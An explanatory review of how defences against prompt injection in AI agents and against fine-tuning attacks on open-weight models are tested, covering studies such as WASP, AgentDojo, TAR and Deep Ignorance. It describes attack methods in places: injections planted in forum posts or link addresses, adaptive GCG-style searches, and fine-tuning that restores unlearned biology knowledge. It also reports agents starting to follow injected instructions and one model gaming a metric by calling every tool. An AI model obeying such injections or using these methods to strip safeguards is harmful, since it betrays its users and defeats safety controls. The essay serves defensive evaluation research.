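The contest provides weaker evidence about how much effort the defences demand of attackers. With one Gemini model, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it, which suggests that MELON made the task much harder. With another, the success rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8% when the team added PromptGuard. The filter is unlikely to have helped attackers. Participants earned more points for shorter successful attacks, so many kept submitting after their first success, and the success rate depends partly on how they spent their time. The number of attempts each person needed before a first success would measure effort better.

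The twelve defences are not a random sample, and the re-tests left out an important type, in which the agent plans its actions before reading any untrusted data so that a planted instruction cannot change the plan. Nasr and colleagues skipped these systems because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, and noted that such systems can do fewer kinds of task. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing defences that control an agent's actions from outside the model, including one that Nasr and colleagues left out. The proposed attacker knows the rules and optimises against them, and the test also measures how much useful work the agent can still do. When the proposal appeared in June 2026, nobody knew whether such defences would withstand a strong attack of this kind.

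## Fine-tuning attacks and the difference between recovering and relearning

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without the developer's filters and train it further. Researchers have therefore tried to build more durable safeguards into the weights. Some are meant to keep a model refusing harmful requests after further training. Others, called unlearning methods, are meant to remove dangerous knowledge so that further training cannot recover it.

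Researchers test such a safeguard by fine-tuning the protected model and measuring what it will then do. If the model stays safe, the safeguard may be durable, or the fine-tuning may have been done poorly. If the model becomes dangerous, it may have recovered harmful behavior that was still in its weights, or learned that behavior from the new data.

### Five training runs instead of one

Qi, Wei and colleagues re-tested two safeguards, RepNoise and TAR, on the models their developers had released (*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2024). RepNoise trains a model so that its activations for harmful questions resemble random noise. Its developers had reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR first removes knowledge relevant to weapons, then trains the model to withstand fine-tuning.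 *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, called it the first method to prove robust in tests of this kind. The paper's tests included attacks of up to 5,000 steps, or updates to the weights.

The original RepNoise code did not shuffle the training examples or make any other random choices, so repeating an attack would have given the same result every time. Qi and colleagues kept the code, data and settings but shuffled the examples. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices). At two of the original learning rates, which control the size of each update, the most harmful of the five resulting models scored almost as high for harmfulness as an undefended Llama 2 7B Chat after the same attack.

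Qi and colleagues tested TAR on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge used as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. Before any attack, the protected model scored about 25%, no better than guessing. TAR's developers had reported that two attacks failed completely and a third raised the score to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the score of the original Llama 3 model before unlearning.

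The published figures fell within the range of the new results, so the developers had measured their runs correctly. But a single failed run is weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. An attack that works in 40% of runs will fail on a single attempt 60% of the time, and five times in a row about 8% of the time. Even five failures in five runs are compatible with a success rate of up to 45% per run, at 95% confidence.

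The best of five runs is a fair measure here because an attacker can test every resulting model and keep the best. Like any best-of-K result, it can rise through luck on the test questions, but luck cannot explain the TAR scores. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions, so a guesser's score would typically vary by only about one percentage point.

### Settings, prompts and averages

Qi and colleagues also repeated the attacks with a widely used training program instead of the developers' own. The attacks became more consistent, and RepNoise no longer gave any clear protection. The two programs differed in several small ways, so this comparison does not show which difference mattered.

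Under some of the original settings, the first few steps of fine-tuning changed the weights so much that they probably damaged the model. When Qi and colleagues chose settings that kept those steps stable, the attack restored most of the model's score every time. This helped to explain how TAR worked, because it showed that TAR had made some training runs go wrong but a stable run could still recover the knowledge.

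The first released version of TAR failed an even simpler test that involved no further training. Its WMDP-Bio score rose from about 25% to over 45% when the researchers put the questions in Llama 3's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the model's written answers. The developers had found biology text in the data meant to preserve the model's other abilities, and they released a second version trained without that text. The second version's score did not jump when the format changed, but it got only 5% of school maths problems right, compared with 74% for the original model, and often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense. A low WMDP-Bio score could partly reflect this wider damage.

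An average across attacks can hide the ones that succeed. TAR's developers tested 28 attacks, but 20 of these were variations of one fine-tuning method on one dataset. Only two used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and needs less compute, and both broke the safeguard. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model at 25% accuracy and two raise it to 60%. The average is 27.5%, even though an attacker who uses either of those two gets most of the knowledge back.

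As with other defences, a failed fine-tuning attack is informative only if the same attack works on an unprotected model. When the safeguard is an unlearning method, the unprotected model already has the knowledge, so the control tests whether it still scores well after the same training. Training that ruins the unprotected model's score could not reveal hidden knowledge in the protected model either.

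*TamperBench* (2026) notes that developers often report that their safeguards resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers have found that the best resist several hundred. It provides shared software for testing this resistance and applies nine attacks to 21 models, some with added defences. Researchers would still need to adapt the attack settings to each safeguard, as the TAR experiments show.

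### Why a restored answer is ambiguous

A model that answers dangerous questions after training on dangerous text may simply have learned the answers from that text. Qi and colleagues therefore trained on other material. After fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, the RepNoise model largely returned to answering harmful questions. Training TAR on data it was supposed to retain also restored much of its WMDP-Bio score. These results are good evidence that the models still had the abilities, provided the training data really was unrelated to them. Related text is easy to include by mistake, as the biology text in TAR's earlier data shows.

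How quickly an ability returns is a less reliable guide. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to sort news articles by topic, then removed its ability to recognise two of the topics. The ability returned after an average of 252 training steps, while a copy that had never been trained on the task learned those topics in 75. The copy was much worse at the other topics, so the two were not well matched, but it shows that a model can gain the ability quickly without hidden knowledge of the task.

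### Testing on facts the attacker did not use

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a control that separates recovery from relearning. They count a fact as removed only if the model's weights and the answer have zero mutual information, meaning that neither reveals anything about the other. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, and a developer had trained a model and removed this fact in the same way, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way.

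Nobody can measure this directly in a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it as follows:

1. They collected facts that a model knew and that could not be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. Knowing when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain does not help anyone guess when Pac-Man came out.
2. They applied an unlearning method to all the facts.
3. They divided the facts at random and trained the unlearned model on four-fifths of them (628 facts).
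4. They tested it on the remaining 157, which had not appeared in that training.

Fine-tuning cannot teach the model facts that were held out of the training data, but it can undo a general tendency to withhold facts of this kind. A high score on the held-out facts therefore means that the knowledge was still in the weights before fine-tuning.

In an invented example, a model knows 1,000 facts, and an unlearning method lowers its score on four-option questions from 80% to 27%. A researcher then trains it on 800 of the facts and tests it on all 1,000.

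| Model after the same training | 800 facts used in training | 200 held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98% | 80% |
| Unlearned model, knowledge hidden | 98% | 76% |
| Unlearned model, knowledge removed | 98% | 27% |
| Model that never had the knowledge | 98% | 27% |

The first column is the same for every model, so testing on the training facts would not show what the unlearning had done. In the second column, knowledge returns only if the unlearning had hidden it rather than removed it.

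Deeb and Roger summarise the result as a recovery rate:

held-out accuracy of the unlearned model / held-out accuracy of the original model

Both models first receive the same training. In the example, the rate is 95% if the knowledge was hidden and 34% if it was removed. The second rate isn't zero because even a model without the knowledge guesses some answers correctly. If the 27% score of the model that never had the knowledge were subtracted from both scores, the rates would be about 92% and zero.

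### What the unlearning methods had left behind

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. One trains the model to give the correct text a lower probability, another disrupts its activations on the chosen subject, and the third trains it on wrong answers. For facts learned in the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%.

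To compare with a model that never had the knowledge, the researchers invented names and birth years and trained an ordinary model on four-fifths of them. Its highest score on the rest, across several settings, was 31.2%, not far above chance. Picking the highest score would raise the result slightly even if the training facts gave no information about the rest. The comparison required invented facts because the model had already learned real ones. For the real facts, the researchers had to rely on having chosen questions that shared little information.

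They also tested whether the method could detect knowledge that they had hidden themselves. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so unlearning could not have changed the stored information. Unlearning lowered the score on these birthdays to 35%, and training on some of them raised the score on the others to 83%. This positive control supports the claim that the method can detect hidden knowledge, although knowledge might be harder to find if a model hid each fact separately.

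When a model had instead learned the birthdays through ordinary fine-tuning, two of the three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35%, which could be close to the rate for guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are stored more superficially and are easier to remove. A developer who tests unlearning only on such facts may therefore overestimate how well it works on knowledge from the original training.

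An earlier version of this experiment gave the opposite result. Some names mistakenly appeared more than once with different birthdays, and the attack seemed to recover the information. A reviewer asked about duplicate names, and after Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates, most of the information no longer returned with those two methods. The control depends on the facts being independent, so it is unsuitable for skills such as programming, where practice on some tasks helps with others.

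### Models that never learned the material

Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the original training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The comparison model had the same design and amount of training text, but its text was unfiltered. The strictest filter used a list of terms related to dangerous biology and removed about 8% to 9% of the documents.

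O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Their longest attack trained the models for 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of biology text. They ran it four times, twice on all the weights and twice with LoRA. The attack text could teach the material, so the attack measures how hard the material is to learn or relearn.

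A second experiment used Wikipedia text unrelated to the biology questions. Fine-tuning on this text quickly restored the knowledge of models protected by circuit breaking, a method that disrupts activations on harmful subjects, but it did not improve the filtered models' scores. This suggests that circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge, while the filtered models had little to recover.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, and they did well when the researchers included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, but every defence failed when the attacker combined fine-tuning with such passages.

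O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not many, since anyone able to run 100 could probably run thousands more. They think good training data may be harder to obtain, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. The study did not test longer fine-tuning runs, larger models or chat models, and multiple-choice questions do not measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

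### A disputed follow-up

Rosati and colleagues re-tested the filtered and unfiltered models in 2026 and argued that the apparent benefit of filtering came from how each model's weights were scaled. Suppose a model's output depends on the product of two weights, a and b. The pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have the same product, so models with these weights give identical answers. But a small training step changes each weight in proportion to the other, so the product changes in proportion to a² + b². This sum is 2 for the first model and about 100 for the second, so the second initially learns about 50 times as fast.

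The researchers rescaled the real models in a similar way, without changing their answers, then trained them on WMDP-Bio questions and tested them on 100 others. These are averages over three runs:

| Model | Questions used in training | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
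| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slower | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling eliminated the filtered model's disadvantage on the training questions and more than halved it on the held-out ones. It also made the unfiltered model, from which nobody had removed any knowledge, look as resistant as the filtered one, so slow learning is weak evidence that knowledge is absent.

The experiment does not show that filtering has no benefit. An attacker could rescale either model, so a fair comparison would also include an unfiltered model rescaled to learn faster. The largest budget was 293 steps on 1,172 questions, far less than in the original study. The rescaling argument is exact only for the simplest training method. With 100 test questions, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

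Deeb and Roger found that some WMDP questions rely on the same information, so the held-out questions are a weaker control than theirs. A model may also be able to answer them using a shortcut. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, about the same as the filtered model's 45.3%, so they used more demanding versions of the test. Repeating the rescaling experiment on those versions, with the longer attack, would test the claim better.

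Both studies of filtering focus on fine-tuning, but an attacker with the weights can also edit them, remove some of them, merge the model with another or steer its activations. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends testing against the full range of these changes and says that current safeguards typically fail across that range. Developers have published few such tests. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer, OpenAI, was known to have reported results from adversarial fine-tuning before its release.

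## Agents that accept an injected instruction but cannot carry it out

A prompt injection can also fail because the agent isn't able to carry it out. Doing what an attacker wants usually takes several steps in a browser or an email account. When an attack fails, the agent may have ignored the planted instruction, or it may have tried to follow it and clicked the wrong button. An agent that tried to follow the instruction could become dangerous once it can use the website properly.

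### How often web agents started and finished

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measured separately whether agents accepted an injected instruction and whether they carried it out. The agents used working copies of a discussion forum and of GitLab, a site where programmers share code. The user asked for something simple, such as upvoting a post, and while doing it the agent came across a post or comment containing the attacker's instruction. The attacker could write posts and comments like any other member, but could not change the rest of the site. The 21 attacker goals included deleting the user's project and changing the email address on the user's account. Pairing each goal with two user requests and two styles of injection gave 84 tests.

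A fixed rule checked whether the site ended up in the state the attacker wanted. GPT-4o read the agent's reasoning and actions to judge whether the agent had begun to pursue the attacker's goal.

| Agent | Began to follow the injection | Reached the attacker's goal | Completed the user's task under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.1% | 1.2% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.5% | 2.4% | 75.0% |
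| GPT-4o-mini with instruction hierarchy | 53.6% | 0.0% | 29.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 6.0% | 56.0% |
| o1 with instruction hierarchy | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |

Across the set-ups, agents began to follow 17% to 86% of the injections but reached the attacker's goal in at most 17% of tests. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence". *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) cites WASP as finding attack success rates of 16% to 86%, without mentioning that these rates include agents that began to follow an injection but did not reach the attacker's goal.

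Instruction hierarchy is a defence that trains a model to give text from its tools less authority than the user's request. With this defence, the share of attacks completed by a GPT-4o-mini agent fell from 2.4% to zero, a difference of only two tests. But the agent began to follow injections more often and completed less than half as many of its users' tasks, so it had probably become worse at using the site. The comparison also doesn't isolate the defence, because the software connecting the model to the browser changed too.

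Some attacks go unfinished for reasons other than lack of skill. In one test, the agent opened the settings page as the injection instructed, then returned to the user's request and got lost. In other tests, the agent may never have seen the whole instruction. One style of injection hid the attacker's goal in the address of a link. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which views the web as screenshots, began to follow 81% of these injections and completed none. When the goal was in plain text, it began to follow 26% and completed 7%. Evtimov and colleagues suggest that long addresses may not have been fully visible in the screenshots.

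The best evidence that agents lack the skill to carry out injected instructions comes from a set of 21 attacks on GPT-4o, in which researchers labelled the agent's actions by hand. In nearly half of the attacks, the agent's first action served the attacker. After that, it often took irrelevant actions, even when its reasoning was still about the attacker's goal.

### Separating ability from judgement

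The attack success rate is the product of two probabilities:

P(agent begins) × P(agent finishes, given that it began)

Suppose an agent starts to follow 40% of injected instructions and completes 10% of those, which gives an attack success rate of 4%. Its successor also starts to follow 40% but completes 80% of those, so the rate rises to 32%. The new agent looks eight times less secure, although it is no more likely to start following an injected instruction.

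The WASP results show some of this effect. The o1 agent finished 14 of the 72 attacks it began (19%), while GPT-4o finished one of 27 (4%). But o1 also began far more attacks, so skill explains only part of the difference in how many each completed. When the team moved the developer's standing instructions to a different type of message, o1 began 49 attacks instead of 72 but still finished 13. Counting only completed attacks would have missed nearly all of that improvement.

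Four conditions help to separate ability from judgement. The first is the user's task with no attack, which shows whether the agent works at all. In the second, the user directly requests the attacker's task, so the agent has no reason to distrust it. This is a positive control on the task. The third is the injection without a defence, and the fourth is the same injection with the defence. Here are invented results for two agents in 100 scenarios:

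| Condition | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| User's task, no attack | 45 completed | 85 completed |
| Attacker's task, requested by the user | 20 completed | 90 completed |
| Injection, no defence | 16 succeed | 27 succeed |
| Injection, with defence | 4 succeed | 9 succeed |
| Success on tasks the agent can do, no defence | 16 of 20 (80%) | 27 of 90 (30%) |
| Success on tasks the agent can do, with defence | 4 of 20 (20%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |

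Agent A has a lower raw attack success rate than Agent B, with or without the defence, but among the tasks each agent can do, A carries out 80% of the undefended injections and B carries out 30%. These percentages assume that every successful injection involved a task the agent could also do on request. The 95% confidence intervals are about 58% to 92% for A and 22% to 40% for B, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the 20 tasks that A can do are probably easier than B's, and a fairer comparison would use only tasks that both agents can do.

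The direct request has two weaknesses as a control. An agent may refuse to post an insult even when its own user asks, which would make it look unable to post at all. The researcher could ask it to post something harmless instead. A direct request is also easier to carry out than an injected one because the agent has only one task. An agent that passes this control may therefore still fail under attack because it is confused.

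Researchers should also run the first two conditions with the defence switched on, to check that it doesn't simply stop the agent from working.

The raw rate still matters to people using the agents today, because more attackers succeed against Agent B and its users suffer the same harm whatever the reason. The conditional rate is more useful for predicting what will happen when a developer gives Agent A a better model.

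### What AgentDojo measures

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark behind many of the re-tests of published defences, covers three of these conditions. It combines 97 user tasks with attacker goals to make 629 test cases in four settings: office work, Slack messages, travel booking and banking. Software checks the state of the simulated accounts afterwards, partly because an injection that works on the agent might also work on a language model acting as the judge. The benchmark reports how many user tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes correctly under attack, and how often the attacker's goal is met. Researchers can run the tests with or without a defence.

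These were some of the 2024 results without an added defence:

| Model | User's task, no attack | Attacker's goal met |
|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 47.7% |

Of the models Debenedetti and colleagues tested, Command R+ had the lowest attack success rate and the lowest score on ordinary tasks. They found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and noted that weak models often fail at the attacker's task even when the injection works. But Claude 3 Opus did almost as well as GPT-4o on ordinary tasks and fell for less than a quarter as many attacks, so its resistance probably doesn't come from lack of skill.

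The missing condition would strengthen that inference, because the attackers' tasks may need different skills from ordinary ones. The attackers' tasks take between one and twenty steps. One, which never succeeded against GPT-4o, requires the agent to both book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. The agent often did only one of the two, and the benchmark counted that as a failed attack.

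The 2024 paper does not report how often agents complete the attackers' tasks when the user requests them. But according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo can run each of these tasks alone as a user request. Researchers can therefore measure the missing rates and publish them with the others.

One defence in AgentDojo restricts the agent to the tools it selects as necessary for the user's request before it reads any outside data. If the user wants a summary of some emails, the agent keeps the tool for reading emails but not the one for sending them. This reduced attack success on GPT-4o to 7.5%. The agent may still accept the planted instruction, but unlike a lack of skill, the restriction doesn't disappear when the model improves. The defence doesn't help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, which was true of 17%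 of the test cases.

### Errors in the tests themselves

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tested two simple filters built from language models. One removes unnecessary private data from what the agent sends to its tools. The other, the Sanitizer, rewrites what the tools return to leave out anything that looks like a planted instruction. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the Sanitizer reduced the attack success rate from 57.7% to zero. The agent completed 74% of its ordinary tasks with the filter and 83% without it.

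The team became suspicious of the benchmarks because such a simple defence had worked so well. In AgentDojo, they found that some injections overwrote information the agent needed. One replaced the items and amounts on a bill the user had asked the agent to pay, so the agent would fail the user's task even if it ignored the attacker. Some scoring rules were also too strict. One counted a task as complete only if the recipient had exactly one new message, so an agent that sent the right message and then another one failed.

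After the team corrected these errors, undefended GPT-4o completed 72.2% of user tasks under attack, up from 60.9%, so the errors had caused some of the damage attributed to attacks. The US AI Safety Institute's modified copy of AgentDojo, *agentdojo inspect*, also fixes bugs in the tasks and leaves out some low-quality ones.

A fault in Agent Security Bench had a much larger effect. The benchmark counted an attack as successful if the agent used a tool belonging to the attacker, but its code added that tool to the agent's selection even when the agent had not chosen it. When the team let the agent choose freely from the full list, which still included the attacker's tools, attack success fell from 73.6% to 9.25%. The original figure might be relevant to an attacker who can tamper with the agent's choice of tools, but such an attacker is far more powerful than one who can only plant text.

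The same benchmark measured usefulness by checking whether the agent had called certain tools. A Llama model got a perfect score by calling every tool available. That flaw would also undermine the first control, because an agent could pass it without understanding the task.

InjecAgent, a third benchmark, does not measure usefulness. It also left defences little room to improve GPT-4o's results, because its basic attacks succeeded against the undefended model only 8.3% of the time and its enhanced attacks only 3.8% of the time.

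Bhagwatkar and colleagues then tried three increasingly strong attacks on AgentDojo's Slack tasks: an existing attack, injections disguised as harmless background information, and injections that a language model revised using knowledge of the defence. The attack success rate against the Sanitizer rose from zero to 12.5% and then 30%. Against PromptArmor, a rival filter, it rose from 8% to 75.5%. The paper's claim of "perfect security" therefore applies only to the benchmarks' original attacks, and even among those, 16% succeeded against the Sanitizer on Agent Security Bench. The team attributes these successes to harmless tools that count as attacks.

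### Eight defences under stronger attacks

InjecAgent's weak attacks also affected earlier tests of defences. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) used 100 InjecAgent cases to test eight defences on an agent using Vicuna-7B and six of the eight on an agent using Llama 3 8B. The defences included filters, warnings in the prompt, paraphrasing of outside text and extra training. Without a defence, the benchmark's own attacks succeeded 56% of the time on the Vicuna agent and 9% of the time on the Llama agent. Extra training reduced the Vicuna agent's rate to 12%.

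The team then adapted GCG and similar searches to each defence and ran them with full access to the models. Every attack success rate rose above 50%, including those for the Llama agent, so that agent's original 9% had not been good evidence of robustness. A trained detector had flagged 61% of the original injections, but it caught only 1% of the new ones aimed at the Vicuna agent and 10% of those aimed at the Llama agent.

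InjecAgent counts an attack as successful at an earlier stage than WASP counts one as completed. It assumes that the agent has already read the planted text and examines only the agent's next one or two outputs, so the agent never has to navigate a real website. For an action such as transferring money, the attack succeeds if the agent issues the command. For data theft, the agent has to issue one command to collect the data and, after a language model simulates the tool's reply, another to send it.

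InjecAgent makes some allowance for weak agents by counting invalid outputs, such as endless repetition or a command in the wrong format, as a separate category. If 20 of 100 attacks succeed and 40 produce invalid outputs, the success rate is 20% of all cases but 33% of valid ones. Zhan and colleagues reported the rate for all cases, so an agent that often produced nonsense would look safer. They also recorded how often the Vicuna agent produced the opening words that the attack was designed to elicit. After the extra training, it often produced those words without going on to issue the command.

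The study did not test whether the defences interfered with ordinary tasks. It also did not report results for the strengthened attacks on undefended agents, so the defences may still have given some protection.

### One attempt or fifteen

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had language models attack each other in 21 scenarios. In one, a model assessing a scientific paper reads a rebuttal containing a false claim of authority to change the reviewers' scores. The attacking model could try up to 15 times, and received the target's earlier replies and whether each attempt had succeeded.

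| Target model | First attempt only | Up to 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Jain and colleagues tested whether repetition alone could explain the increase, since a 1% chance of success on each of 15 independent attempts would give about a 14% chance of succeeding at least once. In three scenarios, they ran an attacker that could not see its earlier attempts or the replies. It won none of 36 contests, while an attacker that could see both won 13. Both attackers had 15 attempts, so learning from failure explains the difference, at least in these scenarios.

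The paper's title calls the benchmark "multi-turn", but the target model began a new session for each attempt, with no memory of earlier ones. In a separate test, giving the target a memory of the earlier attempts reduced attack success from 57% to 31%. When the team also rewrote the attacker's instructions to suit a continuing conversation, the rate fell to 15%. The results are therefore evidence about attackers who can keep starting new sessions, and do not show that long conversations are riskier.

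The scoring also affected the ranking. The main rules check for a particular result, such as an acceptance verdict or a leaked password, and exclude some forbidden text if it appears in a refusal. A broader rule that searched the whole output for forbidden text raised Opus's rate to 15.2% and GPT-5.4's to 10.8%, reversing their order. Some of the added cases were leaks that the main rules had missed, but in others the model had only repeated something the attacker already knew.

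None of the three models had to use a tool in these tests. An attack counted as successful if the model wrote the forbidden answer, so the success rates do not measure whether a model could complete a multi-step browser task.

Developers report their own tests of prompt injection in system cards, the safety documents published with new models. Evtimov and colleagues complain that many of the benchmarks behind these reports are not public. Without access to a benchmark, outsiders cannot directly ask the model to do the attacker's task, switch off the safeguards or allow more attempts, so they depend on the developer to report those results. If a card gave only the success rate for single attempts with safeguards on, a low rate could be due to the safeguards, the model's own judgement, its lack of skill or the small number of attempts.
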